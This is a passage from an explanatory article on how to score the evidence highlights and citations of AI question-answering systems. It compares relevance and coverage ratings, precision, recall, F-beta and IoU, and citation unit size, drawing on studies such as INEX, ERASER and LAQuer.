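The same labels can measure coverage, which is how much of the necessary evidence the system highlighted. In the bridge example, the necessary evidence is sentences 3, 4 and 7.

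| Highlighted sentences | Relevant share | Relevance | Necessary sentences marked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 2/2 | 5 (all) | 2/3 | 4 (most) |
| 1 to 8 | 3/8 | 2 (little) | 3/3 | 5 (all) |
| 1 to 10 | 3/10 | 2 (little) | 3/3 | 5 (all) |

The incomplete highlight gets the top relevance score, 5, even though it doesn't name the bridge. It reads, "It reopened in May 2019. Repairs cost 12 million dollars." Adding sentence 3 would fix this but couldn't raise the score. A system could even get a 5 by highlighting sentence 4 alone. Because the scale measures only the proportion of highlighted text that is relevant, it should be used with a second scale that measures coverage.

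Even the coverage rating of 4 may be too high. A strict rater who counted supported claims instead of sentences would give coverage a 1, because they would accept neither claim without the name of the bridge.

*HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, uses a similar pair of ratings. Judges rate the statements "All important information is present in the summary" and "Only important information is in the summary" on a scale from 1 to 100.

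But people don't always treat two such scales as separate. In *Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX*, Pehcevski, Thom and Vercoustre examined ratings from about 50 users on each of two topics. On a topic about the side effects of virtual reality, users gave the top grade for specificity to 70% of the parts they rated as highly exhaustive. The researchers concluded that users treated the two scales as one and that choosing both grades at once was too demanding.

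Another proposal is to label relevant parts as "broad", "narrow" or "just right". This works for nested sections, but a highlight can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. For example, a highlight of sentences 4 to 7 includes irrelevant details about the schoolchildren and the traffic but leaves out the name of the bridge. Two ratings describe this better (3 for relevance and 4 for coverage), and raters may find them easier to separate if they finish one before starting the other.

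### Choices that change the score

Evaluations differ in what the highlighted text should be relevant to. Riaz and colleagues rated relevance to the question. The CiteVQA judge compares the evidence with the system's answer, and the training judge of Liu, Zhang and Xiao compares it with a reference answer. The choice matters little when the system's answer is correct and complete.

Suppose, though, that the system says the bridge reopened in June 2019 and highlights sentences 3 and 4. These sentences are relevant to the question and support the reference answer, but they contradict the system's answer. Or suppose the system gives only the date and highlights sentences 3, 4 and 7. Sentence 7 is relevant to the question, but the answer doesn't need it.

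Relevance to the answer is the more useful test for someone checking that answer. Raters should still count text that contradicts the answer as relevant, because the reader needs to see it, but they should record the contradiction separately.

When sentences differ in length, the rating can depend on whether relevance is measured by sentences, words or characters. Suppose a system highlights sentences 3, 4 and 7, which are relevant and have five words each, along with an irrelevant sentence of 30 words. Three of the four sentences are relevant, for a rating of 4, but only 15 of the 45 words are relevant, which would give a 2. Words or characters better reflect how much a person has to read, while sentences are easier to count by eye.

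Sentence 3 provides context but gives neither the date nor the cost. If raters count only sentences that state a requested fact, highlighting sentences 4 and 7 gets a 5 for relevance, and adding sentence 3 lowers the score to 4, even though it makes the highlight understandable. A better rule is to count a sentence as relevant if the other evidence is unclear without it.

Riaz and colleagues found that models can also depend heavily on context. When they gave Mistral-7B only the highlighted sentences, its accuracy on PubHealth fell from 76% to 62%. The surrounding text may have contained additional evidence as well as context, but the highlighted sentences were clearly not enough by themselves.

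"About half", the description of a 3, could reasonably mean anything from a third to two thirds. With those limits, the highlight of sentences 1 to 8 moves up from 2 to 3, because three of its eight sentences (37.5%) are relevant, while the whole source stays at 2. Similarly, the judge in Liu, Zhang and Xiao's study could give the same highlight a coverage score of 3 because about half of the evidence is present, or 0 because key pieces are missing.

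The INEX ratings suggest that this is a problem in practice. Pehcevski and colleagues found that when the official assessor gave a part the top grade on both scales, 52% of user ratings matched on one topic and 43% on the other. For parts the assessor rated irrelevant, 57% and 58% matched. For parts rated "fairly" exhaustive and "fairly" specific, only 4% and 16% matched. Percentage limits and worked examples should help, but raters who estimate percentages by eye will still make mistakes near the limits.

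Researchers can score an empty highlight as zero or exclude it, and the choice can have a large effect. Xu and colleagues used their automatic grader to report citation quality both ways, on a scale from 0 to 1. LongCite-9B, a model trained to answer with citations, scored 0.564 when missing citations counted against it and 0.843 when uncited sentences were excluded. The order of the best models changed too. GPT-4o led Llama-3-70b by 0.949 to 0.926 when uncited sentences were excluded, but trailed it by 0.898 to 0.909 when they were counted.

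If relevance and coverage are rated separately, an evaluator can mark relevance "not applicable" and give coverage the lowest score when a system highlights nothing. The system then gets no credit for avoiding irrelevant text, but its failure to show evidence still counts against it. If the source doesn't contain the answer and the system correctly says so, there is nothing to highlight, and neither rating should apply. Giving full marks in such cases would reward systems for text that needs no evidence. Xu and colleagues suspect that an earlier method overrated long answers for this reason.

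## Is it worse to highlight too much or to miss evidence?

A highlight can include text that the answer doesn't need, or leave out text that it does. When systems reduce one error, they often increase the other. An evaluator comparing two highlights has to decide how much each error matters, and the standard formulas weight the errors differently.

### Scoring the overlap

Unneeded text lowers highlight precision, and missing evidence lowers highlight recall. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the overlap by all the text that is in the highlight, the reference evidence or both:

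IoU = overlap / (M + R − overlap)

As before, M is the amount of marked text and R is the amount of reference evidence. IoU, also called the Jaccard index, is 1 when the marked text and reference evidence match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. Highlighting too much and missing evidence both lower it.

For the bridge answer, the reference evidence is sentences 3, 4 and 7. Suppose one system highlights sentences 4 and 7, and another highlights sentences 1 to 8. The first misses sentence 3, which names the bridge. The second includes all the evidence, plus five sentences the answer doesn't need. The last row of the table is for a system that highlights the whole source.

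| Highlighted sentences | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The short highlight scores higher on both IoU and F1. These two measures always rank highlights for a single question in the same order, because IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1). But the long highlight scores higher on F2.

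### How F-beta weighs the two errors

F1 and F2 are versions of one formula, F-beta, with β set to 1 or 2:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

For sentences 1 to 8, F2 is 5 × 0.375 × 1 / (4 × 0.375 + 1), or 0.75.

The formula goes back to *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter by C. J. van Rijsbergen about systems that search for documents. He pointed out that whether one pair of precision and recall values is better than another depends on the user, so he added β to represent a user who considers recall β times as important as precision. The score approaches precision as β approaches 0, and recall as β becomes very large.

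More exactly, β is the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in recall is worth an equal loss of precision, as differentiating the formula shows (the chapter inverts this ratio). Under F2, a system can therefore raise its score by trading precision for an equal amount of recall until its recall is twice its precision.

The effect of β is easier to see if the formula counts errors:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × overlap / ((1 + β²) × overlap + β² × missed + extra)

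In F1, a missed sentence (reference evidence that the system left out) counts as much as an extra sentence (unneeded text that it marked). In F2, a missed sentence counts as much as four extra sentences.

The ranking of the two bridge highlights reverses when β is about 1.83. An evaluator who reports F1 is treating the omission of sentence 3 as a smaller fault than the inclusion of five unneeded sentences, while one who reports F2 is treating it as a larger one.

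The same reversal happens with real systems. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested software that answers questions about research papers by copying out the relevant text. Their test set pairs each of 20 queries with five passages. Annotators marked relevant text in 47 of the 100 passages and found none in the other 53. The table gives the published precision, recall and F1 for three of the systems, along with F2 calculated from those figures.

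| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Small, broader prompt | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The small model is first on F1 and last on F2. It marked nothing in 60 of the passages. Mistral Small with the broader prompt marked nothing in only 35, so Mistral must have marked text in at least 18 passages that had no relevant text. F1 can also hide a large gain in recall. In the two Mistral rows, the broader prompt raised recall by 17 percentage points, which matters to anyone worried about missing evidence, but F1 hardly changed. The test set is small, though, and the researchers could not measure how well their annotators agreed.

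### Counting words or matching spans

Researchers were using overlap to score marked text before LLMs cited sources. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for a label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. They called these snippets rationales and proposed standard ways to compare a model's rationales with the human ones.

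One measure was precision, recall and F1 over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Another was a looser matching of whole spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh because one extra token makes the match fail but usually doesn't change the meaning. They counted a span as a match if its IoU with any human-marked span was above 0.5, and calculated F1 from the matches.

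Span matching gives much lower scores in the bridge example. The reference evidence forms two spans, sentences 3–4 and sentence 7. If a system highlights sentences 4 and 7, its second span matches, but its first covers only half of sentences 3–4. That gives an IoU of exactly 0.5, which just misses the threshold. Only one of the two spans matches, so F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.5. If a system highlights sentences 1–8, it produces one span that matches neither reference span, so F1 falls from 0.55 to 0.

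The choice of metric can also change which model looks better. DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the film reviews, one with human rationales and one without. The version without them scored higher on token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but far lower on span F1 (0.012 against 0.124). It probably marked many of the right words in scattered fragments, which would be unpleasant to read as a highlight.

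Recski and colleagues prefer to count overlapping words, because people differ on whether to mark one long span or several short ones. In their example, two relevant stretches of 45 characters are separated by 10 irrelevant ones, and a system marks all 100. Under exact matching, precision and recall are both 0. Counting the overlap gives a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which is closer to how a reader would judge the highlight.

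Whichever unit evaluators choose, the scores depend on what the annotators were trying to mark. An annotator who wants to show that a review is negative can stop after two harsh sentences, even if there are ten. A system that marks a third harsh sentence then loses precision, even though its choice is correct. DeYoung and colleagues therefore distinguish sufficient rationales from comprehensive ones, which include all the evidence, and they had people mark comprehensive rationales for parts of several datasets. Without comprehensive rationales, recall is only a noisy measure of how much of the evidence a system found.

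Even people don't reproduce the reference evidence exactly. On the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, individual annotators' average token F1 against the reference ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), which compares automatic highlighters with passages that people chose, calls the extent of those passages "somewhat arbitrary". A system with an F1 of 0.8 may be about as close to the reference as another person would be.

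### Marking everything

Recall can't fall when a system marks more text, because extra text never reduces the overlap. Marking the entire source gives a recall of 1 for any question, even if the system hasn't found anything.

The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, uses the example of a search engine that returns every document to explain why F1 is a harmonic mean. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the ordinary average of precision and recall is about 50%, but the harmonic mean is 0.02%.

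That protection is much weaker in a short source, where a larger share of the text is usually relevant. Highlighting the whole bridge text gives an F2 of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.71 for highlighting only sentences 4 and 7. With β set to 3, the whole text would score higher, at 0.81 against 0.69. Putting enough weight on recall can therefore reward a system that highlights everything instead of selecting evidence.

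Precision also depends on the source as well as the system. *Evaluation* gives a formula for this relationship:

precision = recall × g / (recall × g + f × (1 − g))

Here, g is the share of the source that is relevant, and f is the share of the irrelevant text that the system marks. A system that always marks 80% of the relevant text and 20% of the rest has a precision of 0.80 if half of the source is relevant, but 0.17 if 5% is relevant. The system is equally good at telling relevant text from irrelevant text in both cases, so precision scores from different collections aren't directly comparable.

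### What models highlighted in the INEX articles

*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) compares highlights by LLMs with those people made for INEX, the campaign that tested search within documents. It uses the 2009 and 2010 collections, for which assessors were told to mark "all, and only, relevant text" in Wikipedia articles for each search request, so unneeded text and missing text are both errors. The collections have 120 requests and 10,329 pairs of a request and a relevant article. In about 65% of the pairs, the assessors marked a single passage.

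The researchers gave each model a request, an article and six worked examples, and asked it to copy out the relevant parts. Since a model may change a few words as it copies, they mapped its output back to the article by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If an article had "Repairs cost 12 million dollars" and the model wrote "Repairs cost about 12 million dollars", the software would ignore "about" and mark the rest. Such changes were usually minor. In 89% of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs for 2009, fewer than 100 characters had no match in the article.

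The table shows the average scores when the worked examples were very short articles and when they were longer ones.

| Model | Examples | 2009 precision | 2009 recall | 2010 precision | 2010 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Very short | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Longer | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Very short | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Longer | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

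With the longer examples, Llama-3.1-8B highlighted more than half of the article in 80.7% of cases for 2009 and 69.6% for 2010. Those figures alone don't prove over-highlighting, because some articles are mostly relevant. For example, the assessors marked 49,158 bytes of one article that was apparently 58,542 bytes long. The precision scores are better evidence, because they show that on average about half of what the model marked was irrelevant.

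GPT-4.1-mini had higher precision and recall than Llama-3.1-8B with every set of examples. But with the longer examples, its highlights for 2010 were longer than the human ones in 72.1% of cases, while with the very short examples, its highlights for 2009 were shorter than the human ones in 51.1% of cases. The examples in the prompt can apparently change whether a model marks too much or too little.

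A model can also make both errors at different stages. When Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether whole articles were relevant, it rejected 39% of the relevant ones for 2009. A system that used those decisions as a filter and then asked the same model for highlights would miss many relevant articles and highlight too much in others.

Both models were less precise when the evidence was scattered across several passages. For 2009, with the longer examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 when the assessors had marked one passage and 0.50 when they had marked several. Llama-3.1-8B's precision was 0.55 and 0.47, respectively.

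Precision also tended to be lower when only a small part of the article was relevant, especially in long articles. Saha and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack. Some of the drop follows from the formula for precision, and the study doesn't separate that effect from a real difficulty in finding short passages.

The researchers then tried GPT-4o-mini on the hardest cases, where neither model had a precision above 0.2 with any set of examples. Its precision for 2009 was 0.19 to 0.25, compared with at most 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison favors GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers had picked cases where the other models failed. More usefully, GPT-4o-mini improved when the worked examples came from requests for which only a small share of each article was relevant. Its best precision rose from 0.25 to 0.34 for 2009 and from 0.22 to 0.29 for 2010.

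These are small, older models, which the researchers chose partly to limit costs, so the results can't show how well the strongest current models highlight. Highlighting relevant text is also a different task from finding support for an answer. For a request such as "Information about Nobel prize", most of an article could be relevant, while an answer that gives a single date may need only one sentence to support it. There is little information on how well the INEX assessors agreed, so it is hard to know what score a second person would have received.

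Newer LLMs also marked a lot of irrelevant text in the tests by Recski and colleagues, where their precision ranged from 0.30 to 0.45. That task was also about relevance to a query.

### Marking too little

LLMs sometimes highlight too little. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025), models had to select the sentences needed to answer exam-style questions. They tended to choose fewer sentences than human experts, often just one, and their recall was consistently lower than their precision. The researchers suggest that the models gave too little weight to sentences with seemingly minor details that affect the answer.

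Evidence can be easier to miss in long sources. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes software that pulls quotations from public comments to support the concerns it reports. Measured against sentences that experts had selected, the software's recall varied more than its precision and fell as documents got longer, possibly because models overlook relevant text in long documents. But the experts were dividing the comments into separate points for sorting, which differs somewhat from choosing evidence.

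### When does each error matter more?

According to Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, people who search the web want everything on the first page of results to be relevant and don't care about seeing every relevant page. Paralegals and intelligence analysts, by contrast, want to find as much relevant material as possible and will put up with many irrelevant results.

Someone who quickly checks an answer is more like the first group. A reader confirming when Harrow Bridge reopened needs one clear passage, and every unneeded sentence takes time to read. Extra highlighting hardly matters in a ten-sentence source, but highlighting five pages of a manual is little better than highlighting nothing.

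Readers can sometimes find missing evidence quickly. If a system highlights sentences 4 and 7, a reader who wonders what "It" refers to in one of them can look at the sentence before it. If the name were 20 pages earlier, the reader would have to search for it. Overlap scores are the same in both cases because they measure how much text is missing, regardless of where it is.

In a legal or medical audit, missing evidence is usually the more serious error. Suppose a lease allows a tenant to leave with one month's notice, but a clause ten pages later limits this right to the period after the first year. If the system highlights only the first clause, the evidence looks complete. Readers can skip unneeded text, but they can't notice a clause the system left out unless they read the whole lease.

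*SESR-Eval* (2025) applies similar reasoning to systematic reviews, in which researchers try to collect all the studies on a question. If an LLM does the first screening and a person checks what it keeps, the person can discard an irrelevant paper but may never see a relevant one that the LLM dropped. The paper therefore suggests aiming for recall above 0.95 and precision around 0.50. In its tests, precision reached 0.50 only at the strictest cutoff, where recall was lowest.

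Official scores don't always reflect such priorities. ArchEHR-QA is a competition in which systems answer patients' questions from their medical records. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), one task was to find the minimal set of sentences that support an answer, and the organizers scored it by F1. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that favored recall anyway, so that the model writing the answer would have enough evidence. The team says it knew this would lower precision somewhat, and reports a precision of 58.4%, a recall of 62.1% and seventh place.

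### Ways to limit both errors

The simplest precaution is to publish precision and recall next to any combined score. Recski and colleagues also report two measures for whole spans: containment, the share of highlighted spans that lie within the reference evidence, and coverage, the share of reference spans that the highlight covers. With the broader prompt, Mistral Small completely covered 49% of reference spans, up from 18%, but only 28% of its own spans lay completely within the reference evidence, down from 44%. Its F1 stayed at 0.47 despite these changes.

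Evaluators can also separate useful background from irrelevant text. In the 2025 competition, annotators labeled each sentence of a medical note "essential", "supplementary" or "not relevant" (*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, 2025). The strict score counted only essential sentences as correct, and the lenient score accepted supplementary ones too. In the bridge example, annotators might label sentence 8, about the grant, as supplementary. A highlight of sentences 3, 4, 7 and 8 would then have a strict precision of 3/4 and a lenient precision of 1. The team that favored recall in 2026 had a precision of 58.4% under strict scoring and 75.7% under lenient scoring, which means that much of its extra text was related to the answer.

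Another remedy is to limit the length of the highlight. *Overview of the INEX 2010 Ad Hoc Track* describes tasks that restricted the length of results and measures that took reading effort into account. For models that score every token instead of choosing a passage, DeYoung and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in the same dataset.

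A fixed length limit works badly when the amount of evidence varies. For the same query, annotators in the study by Recski and colleagues marked 92 characters of a 4,700-character passage and 1,447 characters of a 1,902-character one. Some evaluations report length without limiting it, as LongCite does for citations.

Evaluators can also compare a highlight with random ones of the same length. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) uses this control to compare the sentences kept by two companies' models. Their selections had an average IoU of 0.455, against 0.121 for random selections of the same size. In the bridge example, eight random sentences would have an average recall of 0.8, so the perfect recall from highlighting sentences 1 to 8 is only 0.2 above chance. Two random sentences would have an average recall of 0.2, and the highlight of sentences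 4 and 7 is 0.47 above that.

Citations need similar safeguards, because a system can raise citation recall by citing in bulk. Evaluators judge a statement's citations together, so adding more will rarely lower recall. Suppose a system cites the full text about the bridge along with nine irrelevant pages. Recall is still 1, but precision drops to 1/10. A leaderboard or training reward that uses only recall would not penalize the nine extra citations.

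Because Wan and colleagues check whether each cited segment is necessary, citing in bulk lowers a system's precision. Their overall score also penalizes citing only a few easy claims, because it multiplies citation F1 by the share of checkable sentences that have a citation. A model with an F1 of 0.9 that cites sources for only a fifth of those sentences would score 0.18.

*RWGBench* (2026), which tests how well models write the "related work" sections of research papers, compares the models' number of citations per sentence with that of human authors. An unusually high rate warrants a closer look, although a sentence that summarizes five studies may well need five citations.

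A system can avoid penalties based on the number of citations by joining its ten pages into one document and citing that once. Citation precision then goes from 1/10 back to 1, but the reader has just as much text to search.

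## How large should a cited passage be?

The size of the passage a system cites is called its granularity. Developers often choose small passages so that readers can check answers quickly. But a small passage can leave out context, and some models seem to cite less accurately when they have to point to single sentences. Joining ten pages into one document raises citation precision, and citing paragraphs instead of sentences can do the same on a smaller scale.

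### The case for small units

A shorter cited passage leaves less to read. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, estimated how much less, using news summaries for which people had marked the supporting text in the source articles. The table gives the average number of characters someone would have to read.

| What the reader checks | Exact spans | Full sentences | Whole documents |
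|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 128 | 279 | 4,680 |
| A whole summary sentence | 231 | 485 | 7,227 |

Small units also make it clear which evidence supports which fact. If the bridge answer cites sentence 7 right after "12 million dollars", the reader can see that this sentence gives the cost. With a citation to the whole source at the end of the answer, the reader has to work out which part gives it.

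A single sentence isn't always the right unit to cite, though. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the date calls it only "the reef", and also lists threats such as pollution, which the answer doesn't need. The paper's solution is to cite the part with the date, along with an earlier clause that names the reef.

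A single full sentence was the right citation in only 15% of the 800 annotated examples. In another 35%, the sentence included irrelevant text, and the remaining 50% needed text from more than one place. These shares probably aren't typical, because some of the examples come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining separate facts.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

A system can keep its citations short by selecting the evidence first. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into three steps:

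1. The model copies out the relevant spans from the source documents.
2. It sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, using the group of spans for that sentence and the text it has already written.

Each group is then the citation for its sentence. For the bridge question, the model would ideally select sentences 3, 4 and 7, put them in one group and write the answer from them.

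Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that cited whole documents. In question answering, their preferred version cited an average of 48 tokens per sentence, against 2,153 for the baseline. Human raters judged 94.4% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% of the baseline's. On news summaries, its citations were also shorter, at 75 tokens against 844, but raters judged only 79.9% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 89.3% for the baseline.

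Of 109 sentences that raters had judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or in the one next to it. The model had apparently added details from just outside the spans it selected. Extending the highlights to full sentences raised the automatic support score by 2.2 percentage points on both tasks, although some of that gain may have come from replacing ungrammatical fragments.

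### Looking up the evidence for one phrase

A reader may doubt only one detail in a sentence, so even a short citation can contain more than they want. LAQuer (Localized Attribution Queries) lets readers select the words they want to check.

Suppose someone selects "repairs costing 12 million dollars" in the bridge answer. A model first takes the bridge's name from elsewhere in the answer and rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone, as "Repairs to Harrow Bridge cost 12 million dollars." The model then copies source text that supports the rewritten statement, and software finds that text in the source. If the answer already has citations, the search covers only the cited text.

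The result should include sentence 7 and the name of the bridge from sentence 3. Without the rewriting step, the model might return only sentence 7, and readers couldn't tell from it what was repaired.

Hirsch and colleagues tested the method with phrases chosen by an LLM and a matching program instead of by readers. For long answers without citations, the method reduced the average amount of text to check from 4,637 content words to 38 (content words exclude common words such as "the").

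The shorter evidence was often incomplete. In a small check by the researchers, the full documents supported 90.9% of the rewritten facts from these answers, but the selected spans supported only 59.5%. For news summaries, support fell from 91.5% to 39.0%. The spans often omitted the wider subject. In one case, they covered several "issues" but not the Supreme Court, which the fact was about. Rewriting a phrase to include its context doesn't guarantee that the model will find evidence for that context.

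### Do people check short evidence faster?

Slobodkin and colleagues timed the six crowdworkers who judged support. Checking news summaries took an average of 22 seconds with highlighted spans and 47 seconds with whole-document citations. Checking answers to questions took an average of 35 seconds with highlighted spans and 59 seconds with whole-document citations.

That is a large saving, but the two methods also produced different texts, and some may have been easier to check. Agreement on support was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). The study also had no condition in which people saw full sentences, so it didn't test whether sentences are the best unit for human checking, although *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that they are.

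Radevski and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether generated answers were correct according to a source text. Each person worked with no highlights, with highlights from a small untrained model, and with highlights from the same model after training on SynQA, the researchers' synthetic data. The researchers varied the order of these three conditions to limit the effect of practice.

| Highlights | Average time | Correct judgments |
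|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Model trained on SynQA | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Poor highlights saved about eight seconds, but people made more mistakes than with no highlights. With only 12 participants, the differences are uncertain. Both models highlighted full sentences, so the study compares highlight quality and can't show which size is best. But if smaller units cause a system to mark the wrong text more often, they could make readers faster and less accurate.

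Links to exact phrases can help people catch errors. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), 21 people answered questions about medical records with the help of AI-generated summaries. When the summaries contained errors, links between phrases in the summary and the record raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%. When experts had already checked the summaries, the increase from 75% to 90% was not statistically significant. The study compared linked summaries with summaries that had no links, so links to whole sentences might have worked as well.

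Readers may also benefit from a way to move from a short excerpt to its context. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that splits an answer into claims and shows excerpts for and against each one. Clicking an excerpt opens its source paper at that passage.

Twenty participants, nearly all graduate students, each revised one AI-generated answer with this interface and another with a baseline. The baseline had two existing tools, one that answered questions about the papers and one that summarized them in a table. With the new interface, participants opened an average of 4.5 papers instead of 1.3, and the median visit lasted 103 seconds instead of 57. An outside expert who didn't know which tool they had used gave the revisions made with the new interface an average grade of 3.65 out of 5, compared with 2.35 for the baseline. Participants also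 added more facts with the new interface (4.4 compared with 3.25). Five people added false information, all while using the baseline.

In a sample of 40 excerpts from the study, the researchers judged only 52.5% relevant. Participants may have coped with the irrelevant ones because they could read the surrounding text, and they rated the source view among the most useful features. Because the interface differed from the baseline in several ways, the results can't be credited to short excerpts alone.

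The order of the evidence can matter too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when an LLM ranked the evidence sentences, compared with 74% when it selected a set of them. With ranking, they also read fewer sentences before deciding (2.48 against 3.85). Good ranking could reduce the need to guess in advance how much evidence to show, since readers can stop when they have seen enough.

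### Models may cite better in larger units

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested how unit size affects the models. They divided each source document into units of k consecutive sentences, where k was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The model wrote an answer and cited the units by number. It always received the complete document, so only the unit boundaries changed.

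The four models were Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B (the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters). They answered 585 prompts, including factual questions and requests to summarize government reports. This produced 60,976 statements across all the unit sizes.

A citation to a larger unit automatically covers more text. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues compared statements that cited similar amounts of text, which they call citation volume:

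V = number of cited units × k

Four single sentences and one four-sentence unit each have a volume of 4. The main comparison covers four models and four ranges of volume, for a total of 16 settings.

An LLM judge scored the citations. Precision was the share of cited units that contained relevant information. Recall was 1 if the cited text as a whole fully supported the statement, 0.5 if it partly supported it, and 0 if it gave no support. F1 combined precision and recall for each statement. The table gives the unit size with the highest F1 and, in parentheses, the gain over the smallest unit in the comparison.

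| Sentences cited | Smallest unit | Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 | 4 (22%) | 4 (29%) | 4 (35%) | 4 (48%) |
| 8–15 | 1 | 4 (67%) | 8 (52%) | 8 (79%) | 8 (52%) |
| 16–31 | 2 | 8 (2%) | 16 (34%) | 4 (70%) | 8 (97%) |
| 32–63 | 4 | 16 (42%) | 8 (39%) | 32 (39%) | 16 (5%) |

The smallest unit was never the best. Units of 4 or 8 sentences had the highest F1 in 12 of the 16 settings, and the median gain was 40%. The correctness of the answers, pooled over all volumes, changed by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

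Wang and colleagues describe the result as a loss from sentence-level citation, ranging from 2% to 97%. But both extremes come from comparisons with two-sentence units, because models rarely cited 16 or more single sentences for one statement. In comparisons with single sentences, the gains ranged from 22% to 79%.

The finding that units of 4 or 8 sentences are best also depends partly on the design. A statement that cites four to seven sentences can't cite an eight-sentence unit, so four was the largest possible size in the first row. In 9 of the 16 settings, the best unit was the largest that could fit, so each statement cited exactly one unit.

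The best size also depended on the task. Among statements from Llama-70B that cited 16 to 31 sentences, units of 16 sentences worked best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to be in long continuous passages, and units of 4 for HotpotQA, where the evidence is scattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that single sentences cut the links between related facts, while very large units add distracting text.

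Unit size could even change which model looked better. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the F1 scores were:

| Model | Two-sentence units | Four-sentence units |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| Llama-70B | 0.398 | 0.677 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.393 | 0.694 |

Llama-8B, the smallest model, leads with two-sentence units and comes last with four-sentence units. This is a good reason not to trust a ranking based on one unit size, but the reversal is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-70B with two-sentence units runs from 0.220 to 0.614, which includes Llama-8B's score, and about three quarters of Llama-8B's lead over Llama-70B came from one of the four datasets.

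Matching the amount of cited text creates another problem because it changes which statements are compared. Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for 1,077 statements when the unit was eight sentences long, but for only 339 when the unit was a single sentence. A model that cites ten separate sentences for one statement may be dealing with an unusually difficult claim or citing carelessly. The main comparison also excludes statements that cite just one sentence, where small units should be most useful.

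A separate test avoids much of this problem. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose the best unit size for each dataset, then applied it to the other half without matching the amount of text. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, and 23% higher on average. This better estimates what a developer might gain, though it still depends on how the score counts units.

### The same text in fewer pieces

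Suppose a system gives the bridge answer and cites sentences 3, 4, 7 and 8. All but sentence 8, about the grant, help to support the answer. If the system cites the sentences singly, precision is 3/4. If it cites the same text as two pairs, 3–4 and 7–8, precision rises to 2/2 because each pair contains something relevant. Citing sentences 1 to 8 as one passage would hide even more irrelevant text.

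| How the system cites the text | Precision by unit | Precision by sentence | Recall | F1 by unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 and 8 singly | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3–4 and 7–8 as pairs | 2/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 8 singly | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 to 8 as one unit | 1/1 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping sentences into pairs raises F1 by 17%, and treating eight sentences as one unit raises it by 83%. The reader has the same text to read in both cases.

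Under the precision measure used by Wang and colleagues, a large passage can score well even if most of it is irrelevant. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision on statements citing 16 to 31 sentences rose from 0.31 with two-sentence units to 0.85 with 16-sentence units. At the larger size, each statement cites only one unit, which counts as fully precise if the judge finds anything relevant in it.

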